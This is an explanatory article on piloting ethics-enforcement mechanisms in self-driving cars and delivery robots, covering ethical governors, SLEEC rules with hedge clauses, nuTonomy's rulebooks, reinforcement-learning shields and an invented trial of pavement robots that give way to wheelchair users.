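# Piloting ethics enforcement in autonomous delivery and transport

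## What ethics enforcement is and why it needs pilots

Ethics enforcement is any mechanism that makes a self-driving vehicle or delivery robot follow stated ethical requirements while it operates. Some mechanisms block actions that break a rule. Others compare possible actions, so that a path scores worse if it exposes a cyclist to more risk. Researchers have proposed such mechanisms since the late 2000s but have tested most of them only in simulation. A pilot puts one on a real vehicle, among people who did not write the software, to find out whether it still works under those conditions.

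These vehicles use an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is active. A delivery robot is a small vehicle that does a similar job at walking pace, carrying goods mainly on pavements (sidewalks). Every such system has an operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers designed it to operate. A delivery robot's domain might be the pavements of one district, by day, when there is no snow.

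### What the planner does and what enforcement adds

The nominal planner is the part of the vehicle's software that would choose its path without ethics enforcement. It uses the objects the sensors have detected, and predictions of where each will move, to work out possible paths for the next few seconds. It scores these paths for progress, comfort and the chance of a collision, sends the best one to the steering and brakes, and then repeats the cycle. Ethics enforcement can change which factors count in the scoring and how much weight each gets. It can also be an enforcement layer, a separate component that checks the planner's chosen path and can block, repair or replace it.

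The nominal planner already handles collision avoidance, but many ethical choices remain, most of them in ordinary driving. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts about an automated car stuck behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The passenger has a meeting to get to, and solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty. The car can wait, squeeze past or cross the lines, and it may well avoid a collision whichever it chooses. However, waiting delays the passenger, squeezing past endangers and frightens the cyclist, and crossing the lines breaks traffic law. The experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about the lines. Suryana and colleagues call the standard collision-avoidance tests "ethically straightforward"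 because everyone involved benefits when the car avoids the crash.

A delivery robot might meet a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement. Its collision avoidance makes it stop, but it blocks the dropped kerb she needs to get out of the road. The robot hasn't touched her, and by the planner's measures nothing has gone wrong. A requirement to leave wheelchair users a clear way through would make the robot back up.

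A person lying on the ground is a harder case. A planner treats the person as a stationary obstacle, and the easiest response is to drive round it. An operator might instead want the robot to stop at a distance and alert a remote operator, who can advise, stop or steer the vehicle from elsewhere. An ethical layer that can only veto the planner's proposals cannot produce that behaviour if the planner never proposes it. For this reason Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, argue that an ethical layer must be able to start actions as well as forbid them. The ethical action can even conflict with collision avoidance. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) discusses a robot that normally keeps clear of people but may bump into someone to keep her from falling into a hole.

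Winfield, Michael and colleagues report in *Machine Ethics* that critics often call all this "safety plus" rather than ethics, and reply that the ethics lies in the designers' intentions, which the robot carries out. They define an ethical machine modestly, as one guided by one or more ethical rules in deciding how to act. The label matters little to someone running a pilot, who needs a written requirement and a way to tell whether the vehicle met it.

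### Why crash dilemmas are a small part of the subject

Public argument about self-driving cars has mostly concerned the "trolley problem", in which a crash is unavoidable and the software must choose whom to hit. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, say that accident scenarios have dominated academic discussion too. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids objected in 2016 that real driving is different. As *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises their point, outcomes on the road are uncertain and the car makes decisions continuously, so it manages probabilities and rarely distributes known harms at a single moment. The Conversation's *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars* says crosswalks, intersections and left turns are the cases that need attention.

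Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejects four arguments for setting trolley dilemmas aside, including the argument that they won't happen, and holds that they can still inform vehicle ethics. He may be right, but a pilot has to measure behaviour, and a trial lasting weeks or months will almost certainly contain no trolley cases. On many routes, though, its vehicles will meet cyclists every day. These everyday choices also come earlier in the chain of events. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) argues for vehicles that anticipate ethical concerns in routine traffic, so that fewer crises arise.

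### The ethical governor and the ethical layer

The idea of a separate component that can overrule a robot comes from military research. In 2009 Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology described a prototype "ethical governor" for an armed drone, borrowing the name from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The prototype, which ran only in a simulator, sat between the drone's control software and its actuators. When the software issued a command to fire, the governor first checked it against prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It then checked whether any rule required the drone to attack, and finally searched for the weapon and release point that would do the least collateral damage. If a check failed, the governor blocked the shot and reported the constraint responsible. In one scenario the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral,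 and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery was protected as cultural property.

Alan Winfield and colleagues in Bristol tested a related idea on physical robots. *On internal models, part 2* (Winfield, 2014) describes a small robot that simulated each of its possible next moves and predicted the result both for itself and for a second robot, which stood in for a human walking towards a hole. If every move left the "human" equally safe, the robot chose among the moves that were safe for itself; otherwise it took the one least bad for the human. It headed off the other robot every time. When the team added a second "human", the robot rescued one of them in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14. There was clearly time to save one, but the robot would start towards one, detect the other, and turn, which Winfield calls dithering. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired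 by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes a later "ethical layer" for NAO humanoid robots, with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a stand-in for a real code. The layer re-evaluated the options about once a second and imposed the best one only if it beat the runner-up by 0.2 on the layer's desirability score, a margin meant to stop needless switching. In four experiments the robot protected itself, obeyed an order to walk into danger, intercepted a "human" at risk, and delayed obeying an order until it had intercepted the "human".

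### What makes a trial a pilot

A pilot is a limited trial in a real setting, designed to answer a question. The people running it write down the question beforehand, along with the result that would mean the answer is no. For example, they might ask whether a robot on a particular route leaves wheelchair users a clear way through as often as the rule requires. A demonstration only has to show that the mechanism can work under conditions its builders have chosen. The purpose of commercial deployment is to move parcels or passengers, and anything people learn about ethics from it is a by-product.

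Winfield's robots show the difference on a small scale. After the first successful runs, he writes, the team wanted more for their paper than "we built it and it works just fine". So they gave the robot a problem whose outcome they did not know, and found the dithering. The test was not a pilot, because it took place in a laboratory with robots standing in for people, but the team learned more from its 14 failures in 33 runs than from the earlier successes.

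Shadow mode is a halfway step in which the enforcement layer runs on the real vehicle without controlling it, and the vehicle logs what the layer would have done. The team learns how often each rule would have fired and on what, but not how pedestrians respond to a robot that backs out of their way, because the robot never does. Before the enforcement layer takes control, the operator needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument has to treat the enforcement layer itself as a hazard, because it could brake the vehicle in front of a lorry.

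### Why simulation cannot settle the matter

Simulation can repeat a traffic scenario exactly, which a street trial cannot, and it can test scenarios that would be too dangerous to stage with real traffic. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, compared planners with different views of risk in 683 scenarios and ran each scenario seven times with different settings, for a total of almost 4,800 runs.

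In a simulation, the facts that the rules depend on are supplied ready-made. Arkin's governor worked from logical statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", and its designers assumed that targets could be identified accurately. Physical robots have also been given facts they would otherwise have had to perceive. Winfield's team told their robot where the hole was, and the NAO robots wore helmets with reflective beads so that overhead cameras could report their positions 30 times a second. Pedestrians don't wear such markers. Winfield and colleagues note that perceiving risk and context is hard enough in controlled surroundings and harder outside them, and that the risk itself depends on context, such as whether a person is frail or a nurse is present. The rule "stop for a person on the ground" is easy to write, but I would expect a vehicle to have trouble telling a man who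 has collapsed from one who is mending his bicycle, or from a heap of coats.

The models of people used in simulations are crude as well. In Vanderelst and Winfield's layer, the model of the human had four parts: she walks in a straight line to her goal, she is less safe the nearer she gets to the danger, she stops within half a metre of the robot, and she prefers her orders to be followed. In Tolksdorf and colleagues' study, the other road users do not react to the car. The researchers also set by hand how unsure those road users were about the car's next move, because models of that are still at an early stage. A real cyclist who hears a car slow down behind her may wave it past, speed up or wobble. Vanderelst and Winfield answer that a model of the human only has to match the robot's complexity and field of use, and they think this is feasible for driverless cars. They may be right, but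 checking whether a particular model is good enough requires observing real people.

Rule-based systems also cope badly with situations nobody anticipated because, as Nallur (2020) points out in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, the designer must decide in advance which rules to include. Simulators have the same weakness, and if one team writes both the rules and the test scenarios, both are likely to miss the same situations. Nallur also found no agreed way to validate these systems; many researchers pose a dilemma and count it a success if the machine resolves it in a particular way. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that software has a stated property, does not solve the problem either. Bremner and colleagues verified the decision-making part of their robot's ethical layer, but they acknowledge that in an unpredictable world such a proof can show only that the robot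 acts for the right reasons given what it believes, not that it always does the right thing. The proof would still hold for a robot that drove past the collapsed man because it had classified him as a heap of coats.

A pilot also misses some situations, because it samples only those that occur on its route. But the people on that route are real, and the vehicle has to determine who they are and what they are doing without being given that information.

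### Should machines have ethical rules at all?

Some critics think the whole undertaking is a mistake. Stephen Cave and colleagues, who surveyed the risks of machine ethics in 2019, warn among other things that an ethical machine may fail or be turned to bad ends, and that people who hand moral choices to machines may lose some of their own moral agency. Existing designs give grounds for the first concern. Nallur calls the ethics of the Vanderelst and Winfield robot extremely fragile, because a small change in the code, even a typing error, could reverse its priorities. The layer that *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) describes can enforce a behaviour as well as prevent one, so anyone who rewrites its rules can use it to push the robot into actions they choose.

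The usual reply is that no vehicle is neutral. bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, gives the example of an automated car moving closer to a cyclist, which makes a collision more likely and also makes serious harm to the cyclist more likely if one happens. The passing distance set in the software therefore determines how much danger the cyclist bears, whether or not the engineer thought of it as an ethical choice. When Tolksdorf and colleagues had their planner count everyone's risk instead of only the car's, the risk cost to each of the other road users fell by 8.4% to 22.3%, while the car's rose by 7.5% to 8.7%. The road users in their study never react, so these percentages should not be applied to real streets. They do show that a planner that minimises only its own risk can leave other people with more risk without anyone having chosen that.

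I find no good answer to this reply as far as it goes.

The reply refutes the idea that leaving ethics out makes a vehicle impartial. This matters more at scale, because a manufacturer's setting goes into every car it sells, while one driver's habits affect one street at a time. But a bad ethical rule would also go into every car, and the reply doesn't address corruption. A separate layer helps there by allowing inspection. Vanderelst and Winfield note that engineers can examine and verify it independently of the rest of the controller, and Bremner and colleagues add a recorder that logs its reasoning for outsiders to check afterwards. The reply also doesn't show that a car with an explicit passing rule treats cyclists any better than a car with a carefully tuned planner and no such rule. Finding out would require driving both past real cyclists and measuring the gap each car leaves.

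## Deciding and writing the rules

Before a team can test a car or robot that follows explicit ethical rules, it has to write them. It collects norms from the law, official ethics guidance and the people the vehicles will affect, and turns them into conditions that sensors can detect and actions that the vehicle can take. Then it decides which rule takes priority when two can't both be followed, and checks the whole set for conflicts and gaps.

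The example here and in later sections is an invented trial. A company runs 20 delivery robots in one town, and each makes 15 deliveries a day, for a daily total of 300. The company wants its robots to give way to wheelchair users on narrow pavements and to fetch help for anyone lying on the ground.

### From principles to things a robot can do

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, set out a procedure for turning principles into rules, using the example of a robot that helps people dress at home. They call the results SLEEC rules because they are based on social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. The team first lists principles such as privacy, autonomy and avoiding harm, drawing on laws, professional codes, moral philosophy and the people affected. Because a robot cannot execute a principle like "respect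 autonomy", the team finds a proxy for each one, such as asking for consent. It then maps the proxies to the robot's capabilities, since a robot that cannot read facial expressions cannot follow a rule about them. This map yields preliminary rules. Users, lawyers and other experts look for concerns and conflicts in each rule, the team adds exceptions, and the cycle repeats until nobody raises anything new.

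For the delivery robots, the principle of equal access might become "leave a wheelchair user a clear way through". To follow this rule, a robot needs a camera system that recognises wheelchairs, a measurement of the pavement's width, a map of the kerb ramps (dropped kerbs) and the ability to reverse. If the company has no map of kerb ramps, it must survey them or give up any rule that mentions them. The duty to help someone in danger might become "tell a human", because the robot can't give first aid or reliably distinguish illness from sleep. Townsend and colleagues offer their procedure as a proof of concept and say they set aside many questions of feasibility.

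### What the Highway Code leaves open

The law seems the easiest source of norms because it is already written down. For *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022), Collenette, Dennis and Fisher went through all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code by hand. They left out those that do not apply to automated cars, split others into parts, and wrote the resulting 313 rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. Their program, RoTRA (Rules of the Road Advisor), takes a car's intentions and its beliefs about its situation and returns a list of actions, labelled "must" where the law requires them and "should" where the Highway Code only advises them.

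Rule 226, on fog, was easy to code. Headlights must be on and fog lights should be on when visibility is seriously reduced, and fog lights must be off when visibility improves. But when a car leaves fog with its fog lights on, RoTRA gives it four instructions: turn the fog lights off, drive with care and attention, do not drive dangerously, and show consideration for others. Only the first specifies a definite action. Collenette and colleagues left "considerate" undefined because defining and measuring it was outside the scope of their work.

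*Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) notes that a driving examiner interprets the rules and watches for violations of that interpretation. This helps human drivers cope with such wording, but for a robot, somebody has to write the interpretation down.

Coding only the legal duties does not solve the problem, because much of what people mean by considerate driving is in the advisory rules. In a simple simulation, Collenette and colleagues compared a car that followed all of RoTRA's advice with a "morally bankrupt" one that obeyed only the "musts". The second car turned right in front of oncoming traffic and stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower vehicle. They judged that it was, strictly speaking, driving legally but would fail a driving test.

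Some rules also assume a human body. Rule 161 tells drivers to use all their mirrors, and *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) questions whether a car whose sensors look directly backwards needs mirrors at all. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) nevertheless proposes a single code for human and automated drivers, for fairness. Even a perfect coding of the road rules would give a pavement robot little guidance. RoTRA was designed for cars, so it omits Rule 37, which covers powered wheelchairs and mobility scooters. The delivery company will therefore have to write most of its rules itself.

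### If, then, unless

A SLEEC rule has a default ("if this, then do that") followed by any number of exceptions. In Townsend and colleagues' main example, a robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. Each "unless" begins a hedge clause, whose response replaces the previous one when its condition holds.

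De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, who built software that enforces such rules, describe the convention as giving the last clause priority. The short version, "the last clause that holds wins", can mislead. They take their order of evaluation from Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, where a clause counts only if every earlier condition holds too. For a rule with main condition C0, exceptions C1 and C2, and responses O0, O1 and O2, the logic is:

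- If C0 holds and C1 does not, do O0.
- If C0 and C1 hold and C2 does not, do O1.
- If C0, C1 and C2 all hold, do O2.

Distress therefore matters to the curtain decision only when the user is undressed. If the user is distressed but dressed, the default opens the curtains anyway, so this causes no harm.

De Sanctis and colleagues wrote a rule for what a rehabilitation robot does when a patient stops exercising. By default, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it encourages her instead. If it has already encouraged her, it asks for her input on a screen, and if the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. The robot considers each exception only if the previous one applies, so under this rule it doesn't alert a nurse about a hurt patient it hasn't yet encouraged. The designers intended this,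 to avoid needless interruptions, and they say the robot's main program should deal with severe problems. The delivery company should write a separate rule for emergencies, because a system may never reach an exception at the end of a chain.

Rules can also use "within" to set a deadline and "otherwise" to give a fallback. In an example from *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024), a robot must examine a patient within 30 minutes, or otherwise visit the patient within a further five minutes. If a rule requires a robot to alert someone but sets no deadline, a robot that has not yet done so could still do it later, so nobody can show that it broke the rule.

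### The trial's two rules

The company's rules use this form. All the distances and times are invented.

> **Rule 1.** If a wheelchair user within 10 metres is heading towards the robot, and the pavement is less than 2 metres wide or the robot is blocking a kerb ramp, the robot pulls in to the kerb side and stops within 5 seconds, leaving her at least 1 metre of space. If it can't, it backs up to the nearest place where it can. If stopping there would block a kerb ramp, it instead moves clear of the ramp within 10 seconds, or alerts the remote operator if it can't.

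> **Rule 2.** If a person is lying on the ground within 10 metres of the robot, the robot stops at least 2 metres from the person, alerts the remote operator within 5 seconds, and stays where it is until the operator releases it.

Every term in these rules needs a test that the software can run. The definition of "wheelchair user" has to either include or exclude people on mobility scooters, and "heading towards" depends on predicting her path. The 2-metre cut-off treats a pavement of 1.99 metres differently from one of 2.01. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, propose coding SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, in which a condition can hold to a degree. This suits a word like "narrow", but it makes a violation harder to establish afterwards. For a first pilot, a sharp cut-off that people can argue about is probably better.

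### Ranking rules against each other

Hedge clauses order the exceptions within one rule, but they do not settle which of two separate rules gives way. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe how the self-driving company nuTonomy handled conflicts between rules. In a rulebook, each rule is a function that assigns every possible path a violation score, where zero means full compliance. A speed rule might count the seconds above the limit, and a collision rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. No path is ruled out entirely, so the car can still choose the least bad one when every path breaks a rule.

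The rules are ranked in a pre-order, which allows ties and unranked pairs. Path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less than y does. A path can therefore make up for a worse score on one rule only with a better score on a more important one.

Suppose an obstacle blocks part of a car's lane. The car can stay behind it, squeeze past within the lane, swing out over the line, or swing out further on a longer path. The rulebook ranks getting past highest and keeping the path short lowest. Clearance from the obstacle and staying in lane come in between, with neither ranked above the other. Any way past is therefore better than staying behind the obstacle, and the shorter swing is better than the longer one. The rulebook doesn't rank squeezing past against the shorter swing, so the engineers can choose. Ranking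 clearance above lane-keeping makes the car swing out, and the opposite ranking makes it squeeze past. Suryana and colleagues' experts faced much the same choice with their slow cyclist.

Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, for cars that drove themselves within a limited domain. They estimated that complete coverage of the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including details such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. These are the company's own figures.

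Researchers at nuTonomy's successor, Motional, kept working on the idea. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that tries to satisfy every rule and, when it can't, relaxes rules according to their priority. The researchers also turned it into a pass-or-fail test, in which a recorded path fails if the controller can find another that violates the ranked rules less. A pilot program could run such a test on its driving logs. The evidence comes from simulated driving scenarios, so it doesn't show how many rules, if any, Motional's cars used on the road.

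### Finding conflicts and gaps

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a software tool that checks a set of SLEEC rules for five kinds of fault. One is the situational conflict, in which a rule usually works but clashes with another in some feasible situation. In the paper's example, one rule concerns a person on the floor who has not agreed to a call to the emergency services, and another requires that call within 300 seconds of a smoke alarm. The rules clash only if the smoke alarm and the situation on the floor occur together.

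The trial's two rules can conflict in this way. A robot is travelling along a pavement 1.6 metres wide when it detects a man lying 3 metres ahead. Under Rule 2 it stops, alerts the operator and stays put. It has stopped on a kerb ramp. Twenty seconds later, while the operator is still on another call, a wheelchair user crosses the road towards the ramp. Rule 1 now requires the robot to clear the ramp within 10 seconds, but Rule 2 requires it to wait for release, which would leave the wheelchair user stuck in the road.

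Ranking Rule 1 above Rule 2 would get the robot off the ramp. It would also allow Rule 1 to prevail in encounters that nobody has thought about, so the company adds a hedge clause for this one:

> **Addition to Rule 2.** As an exception, if the robot is blocking a kerb ramp and a wheelchair user within 10 metres is heading towards it, the robot moves clear of the ramp, keeping at least 2 metres from the person on the ground, and stops. It alerts the remote operator within 5 seconds, if it has not already done so, and stays there until the operator releases it.

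The clause has to repeat the duty to alert because a hedge clause replaces the entire earlier response. If it mentioned only the move, a robot that found the man and the wheelchair user at the same time would have no duty to call anyone. If no clear spot is within reach, Rule 1's fallback still brings in the operator.

A gap is harder to notice, because something bad happens even though the robot obeys every rule. Suppose Rule 1 had applied only to narrow pavements. A robot waiting to cross from a pavement 3 metres wide could then stand on the ramp indefinitely. The exception about ramps would not prevent this, because it applies only when the rule's main condition holds. Rule 1 therefore applies when the robot is on a narrow pavement *or* blocking a ramp.

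Rules can also stop a robot from doing its job. On a warm day beside a park, Rule 2 would halt a robot for every sunbather within 10 metres. The company could limit the rule to people on pavements and roads, but the robot would then drive past someone who had collapsed on the grass.

Checking two rules for conflicts by hand is easy, but a set of 200 rules has 19,900 pairs. Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as the set grows. Software can do much of the searching, but it only covers situations that the rules can describe, so it won't find a conflict involving a guide dog if no rule mentions guide dogs.

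### Who may decide

The ranking of rules determines who bears the harm, as one of Censi and colleagues' planning experiments shows. They simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, when the car was travelling at 9.5 metres a second and could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planned path swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because this left more distance to brake. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault, the planned path stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed. The second ranking protects the company from blame but makes the crash more severe. Censi and colleagues conclude that engineers should not make such choices, and that national or global regulation should set the priorities for safety and liability after an informed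 public debate.

Two official bodies have done part of this work. In 2017 the German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 rules, some of which German law has since adopted. The rules put human life above animals and property and, for unavoidable accidents, forbid any distinction by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission issued 20 recommendations, including one to redress inequalities in vulnerability among road users.

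Rule 1 singles out wheelchair users, but it doesn't break the German ban, which is about who gets hit when a crash is unavoidable. The rule decides who gets the pavement when nobody need be hurt. The European recommendation supports the rule's aim. But both documents are about road vehicles, and neither specifies how much room a wheelchair user needs or where a delivery robot should wait.

The company has to ask disabled pedestrians about those details before it fixes the distances. Wheelchair users can tell it whether 1 metre is enough when the pavement slopes, and whether a robot backing towards a ramp is more alarming than one that stays still. Other disabled people may have different needs. A robot that pulls in beside the buildings leaves the kerb clear, but it obstructs a blind person who follows the wall with a cane. Rule 1 therefore sends the robot to the kerb side, which makes the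 ramp exception even more important.

Townsend and colleagues treat consultation as the source of the rules' legitimacy, and they warn that it may expose disagreements that discussion will not settle. The company will still have to choose, and it should record who disagreed, who made the decision and why, so that anyone judging the pilot can tell a considered choice from an oversight.

### Learning the norms from ratings

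A team could show people pairs of manoeuvres, ask which is more ethical, and train the software on the answers instead of writing rules. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Ethical Decision Head* with 200 imaginary scenarios in which a crash is imminent. Each scenario was a list of 40 numbers describing speeds, lanes and people, and the software could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. A codebook defined the utilitarian answer as the one with the fewest pedestrian casualties. The software matched the codebook in 42.5% of the test scenarios when human ratings shaped its training, whereas its accuracy peaked at 90.3% without them.

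In about half of the scenarios, the software chose self-sacrifice over minimising casualties. Mbrice and colleagues attribute this to the raters, who had rewarded self-sacrifice, so on their account the software learned ethics as people practise it.

The study had only two raters, both from a college population, and the researchers don't claim that its results apply to people in general. Some of the gap may also come from faulty training rather than from what the raters valued, and the study can't separate the two. The software trained on ratings never swerved left, although this was the right answer in half of the scenarios, and when the researchers analyzed the reward signal, they found that it had overfitted to noise in the ratings. A second experiment, in which staying on course was always the correct "Kantian" answer, tested only whether the training ran properly.

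The advantage of learned norms is that people can often recognise considerate behaviour they could not define. For a pilot, though, written rules have a stronger advantage because, unlike a trained model, they have clauses that people can question and amend. Anyone who reads Rule 1, for example, can ask what happens on a wide pavement, and the company can fix the rule before a robot leaves the depot.

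The two methods can be combined. Censi and colleagues suggest learning quantities such as the minimum clearance from data, while people write the safety rules and keep them at the top of the ranking. In the trial, people would write the rules that a robot gives way and must not block a ramp. Ratings collected from many wheelchair users on real pavements could replace the invented figure of 1 metre.

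## Enforcing rules by blocking or replacing actions

Written rules take effect only when software applies them as the vehicle moves. The software usually runs a loop in which it observes the surroundings, works out which rules apply, tests the action the nominal planner proposes, and then allows the action or changes it.

Designs differ in where they intervene in this loop. A shield removes forbidden actions before a learned policy chooses among the rest. An enforcement layer with written rules may issue its own instructions whenever a rule's condition holds, regardless of what the planner proposed. A supervisor may wait until the vehicle's behaviour has become unreasonable towards somebody before ordering a new plan.

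### A shield for a learned policy

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives numerical rewards for good results and gradually forms a policy that picks an action in each situation. If the only reward is for fast deliveries, the agent does not learn to consider the people in its way. Designers can add rewards for good conduct, but then they have to decide how many deliveries a rescue is worth. A shield restricts the agent's choice of actions without changing the rewards.

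In 2021, Emery Neufeld and colleagues built an early version, a "normative supervisor" that used a logic of obligations to filter out impermissible actions. Its designers had to supply all the norms in advance. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) keeps the filter but lets the agent learn its rules by being corrected one case at a time.

Their test case is a delivery agent on a small grid, which has to carry a package across a river by a narrow bridge. People wander about the map. Some fall into the water and drown unless the agent pulls them out, and if the agent walks into someone on the bridge, that person goes into the water too. The environment labels each situation with the facts that matter morally, and the agent should end up with two default rules:

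- If a person is on the bridge, do not push anyone off it.
- If a person is in the water, rescue them.

Baum and colleagues use a logic from the philosopher John Horty, in which a default rule gives a reason that a stronger reason can defeat. The rule binds the agent if its condition holds and no other rule the agent has accepted, and no higher-ranked rule that applies, contradicts it.

The agent computes conflicts between obligations itself, so nobody has to list them beforehand. For each obligation, it finds the set of next moves that would comply. Suppose it is standing directly above someone on the bridge while another person is drowning further down. Only a step down begins the rescue, but the obligation not to push people permits every move except a step down. The two sets have no move in common, so the obligations conflict and the ranking decides between them. If the agent could reach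 the drowning person another way, it would have to meet both obligations and would not use the ranking.

If the agent hasn't yet learned a ranking, it picks one of the conflicting obligations at random to avoid standing still for ever. That is harmless on a grid, but on a pavement an operator would do better to have the robot stop and call for help.

The corrections come from a "moral judge", which can be a person, a group or a program. When the agent violates an obligation, the judge names the obligation and the fact behind it, for example that the agent should have rescued someone because that person was in the water. The agent adds this rule if it doesn't already have it, and ranks it above the rules it had just acted on. The agent starts with no rules, so it learns all of them from the judge. Baum and colleagues think people find this kind of criticism natural to give. They also expect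 people to contradict themselves, and leave that problem for later work.

Their paper contains no experiments. Dargasz, one of its co-authors, tested the approach in a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), and also changed the design. In the 2024 version, every obligation passed through the shield, including rescue, and somebody had to supply the moves that would begin a rescue from every possible position. Dargasz kept the shield for prohibitions and trained a separate policy for rescue, which takes control when the duty arises.

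The split makes sense because an agent can usually obey a prohibition while continuing its delivery, whereas a rescue requires it to stop delivering. A filter also can't enforce a duty that has no deadline. If people in the water never drowned, an agent could keep putting off the rescue without violating the duty at any particular moment. The invented company's Rule 2 contains both kinds of requirement. A shield could enforce the prohibition on coming within 2 metres of a person on the ground, but a filter on the robot's movements can't make it alert an operator.

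### What the bridge experiments found

Dargasz's agent has three neural networks. One learned to deliver, one learned to rescue, and the third, the guard network, learned to predict which moves would push somebody off the bridge. The delivery network ranks the possible moves, and the shield lets through the highest-ranked move that the guard network has not scored above 0.8 for risk. Over 100 episodes, a program acting as the judge taught the agent both rules and that rescue comes first.

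In 1,000 test episodes on a 7-by-7 grid, the agent delivered the package every time. Someone ended up in the water in 631 episodes, and the agent rescued them every time. It also pushed people off the bridge 44 times. It had detected a conflict between its two rules in exactly 44 episodes, so it was doing what the judge had taught it when it pushed them.

They were probably avoidable, though. Dargasz trained another agent for comparison, using a method by Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that combines delivery, rescue and pushing into a single reward and calculates how much weight the ethical part needs. This agent also made every delivery. It completed a rescue in all 874 episodes that needed one and pushed nobody. When a person blocked the bridge, it waited one step for them to move on, which the first agent's strict ranking did not allow, and still reached the swimmer in time.

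Dargasz defends the ranking, arguing that the judge had no information about how long people stay afloat or whether a collision would really knock someone in. The comparison agent had also learned things it could not have learned on a real street. For example, it walked to the spot where a person always fell into the river and waited there for the fall.

The defence gets harder to accept when outcomes are uncertain. Dargasz placed the first agent in the dilemma 1,000 times, with a 50% chance that a collision pushes the person in and a 10% chance at each step that the swimmer drowns. The agent pushed 456 people in and arrived in time for 761 rescues. When the chance of drowning rose to 30%, it pushed 450 in and completed only 413 rescues. Its reasoning was the same throughout, because the ranking of duties does not depend on how likely the rescue is to succeed. Dargasz concedes that such results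 may make people resent the chosen priority. A company with delivery robots on a pavement should not let them run into people under any ranking of duties, and it has less need to, since its robots can only summon help.

The agent can also have the right rule and still not act as the judge intended. The judge expected it to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it. The guard network had learned from penalties for actual pushes, so the agent walked onto the bridge and up to people without touching them. The judge also wanted the agent to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but it went to the nearest person. In both cases a display of the agent's reasoning would have shown the correct rule, but that would not reassure a wheelchair user who finds a robot 10 centimetres from her footrest.

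The most worrying result for a pilot is that a trained agent became unsafe when the layout changed. Dargasz trained the agent on a map with two bridges and a person who always stood on one of them, then moved the person to the other bridge. The guard network gave the newly occupied bridge a low risk score, and over 1,000 episodes the agent pushed the person off 438 times without registering any conflict. With a retrained guard it pushed nobody, but the delivery network kept steering it toward the blocked bridge, and it completed only 586 deliveries. The agent regained a perfect score only after both networks were retrained. The comparison agent also failed on the new map, with 195 pushes and 477 deliveries.

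Dargasz points out that training on a wider variety of maps might have prevented this, and the agent coped with a busier 9-by-9 grid after training on it. But the shield relied on a learned estimate, which failed when one person stood somewhere new. Dargasz also describes the guard as highly prototypical. It doesn't plan ahead, and it assumes that at most one move in any position is dangerous, which would be false for a robot with a pushchair in front of it and a dog behind it.

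### Rules as a running model

SLEEC@run.time, which De Sanctis and colleagues built to enforce rules with hedge clauses, is a software layer that wraps around a finished robot. It does not learn, and it uses a standard loop for self-adjusting software: monitor, analyse, plan and execute.

The monitor collects readings from the robot's own perception system and turns them into the conditions that the rules mention, such as "the user is not exercising". A component called the enforcer handles both analysis and planning by applying the rules to the current conditions to produce a list of obligations. The executor translates each obligation into tasks, which the robot's own control software carries out in place of whatever it had planned. The software switches to these tasks only from a stable state in which a change of behaviour is safe. A delivery robot halfway across a road is not in a stable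 state, so its makers would have to decide which obligations can wait until it reaches the other side.

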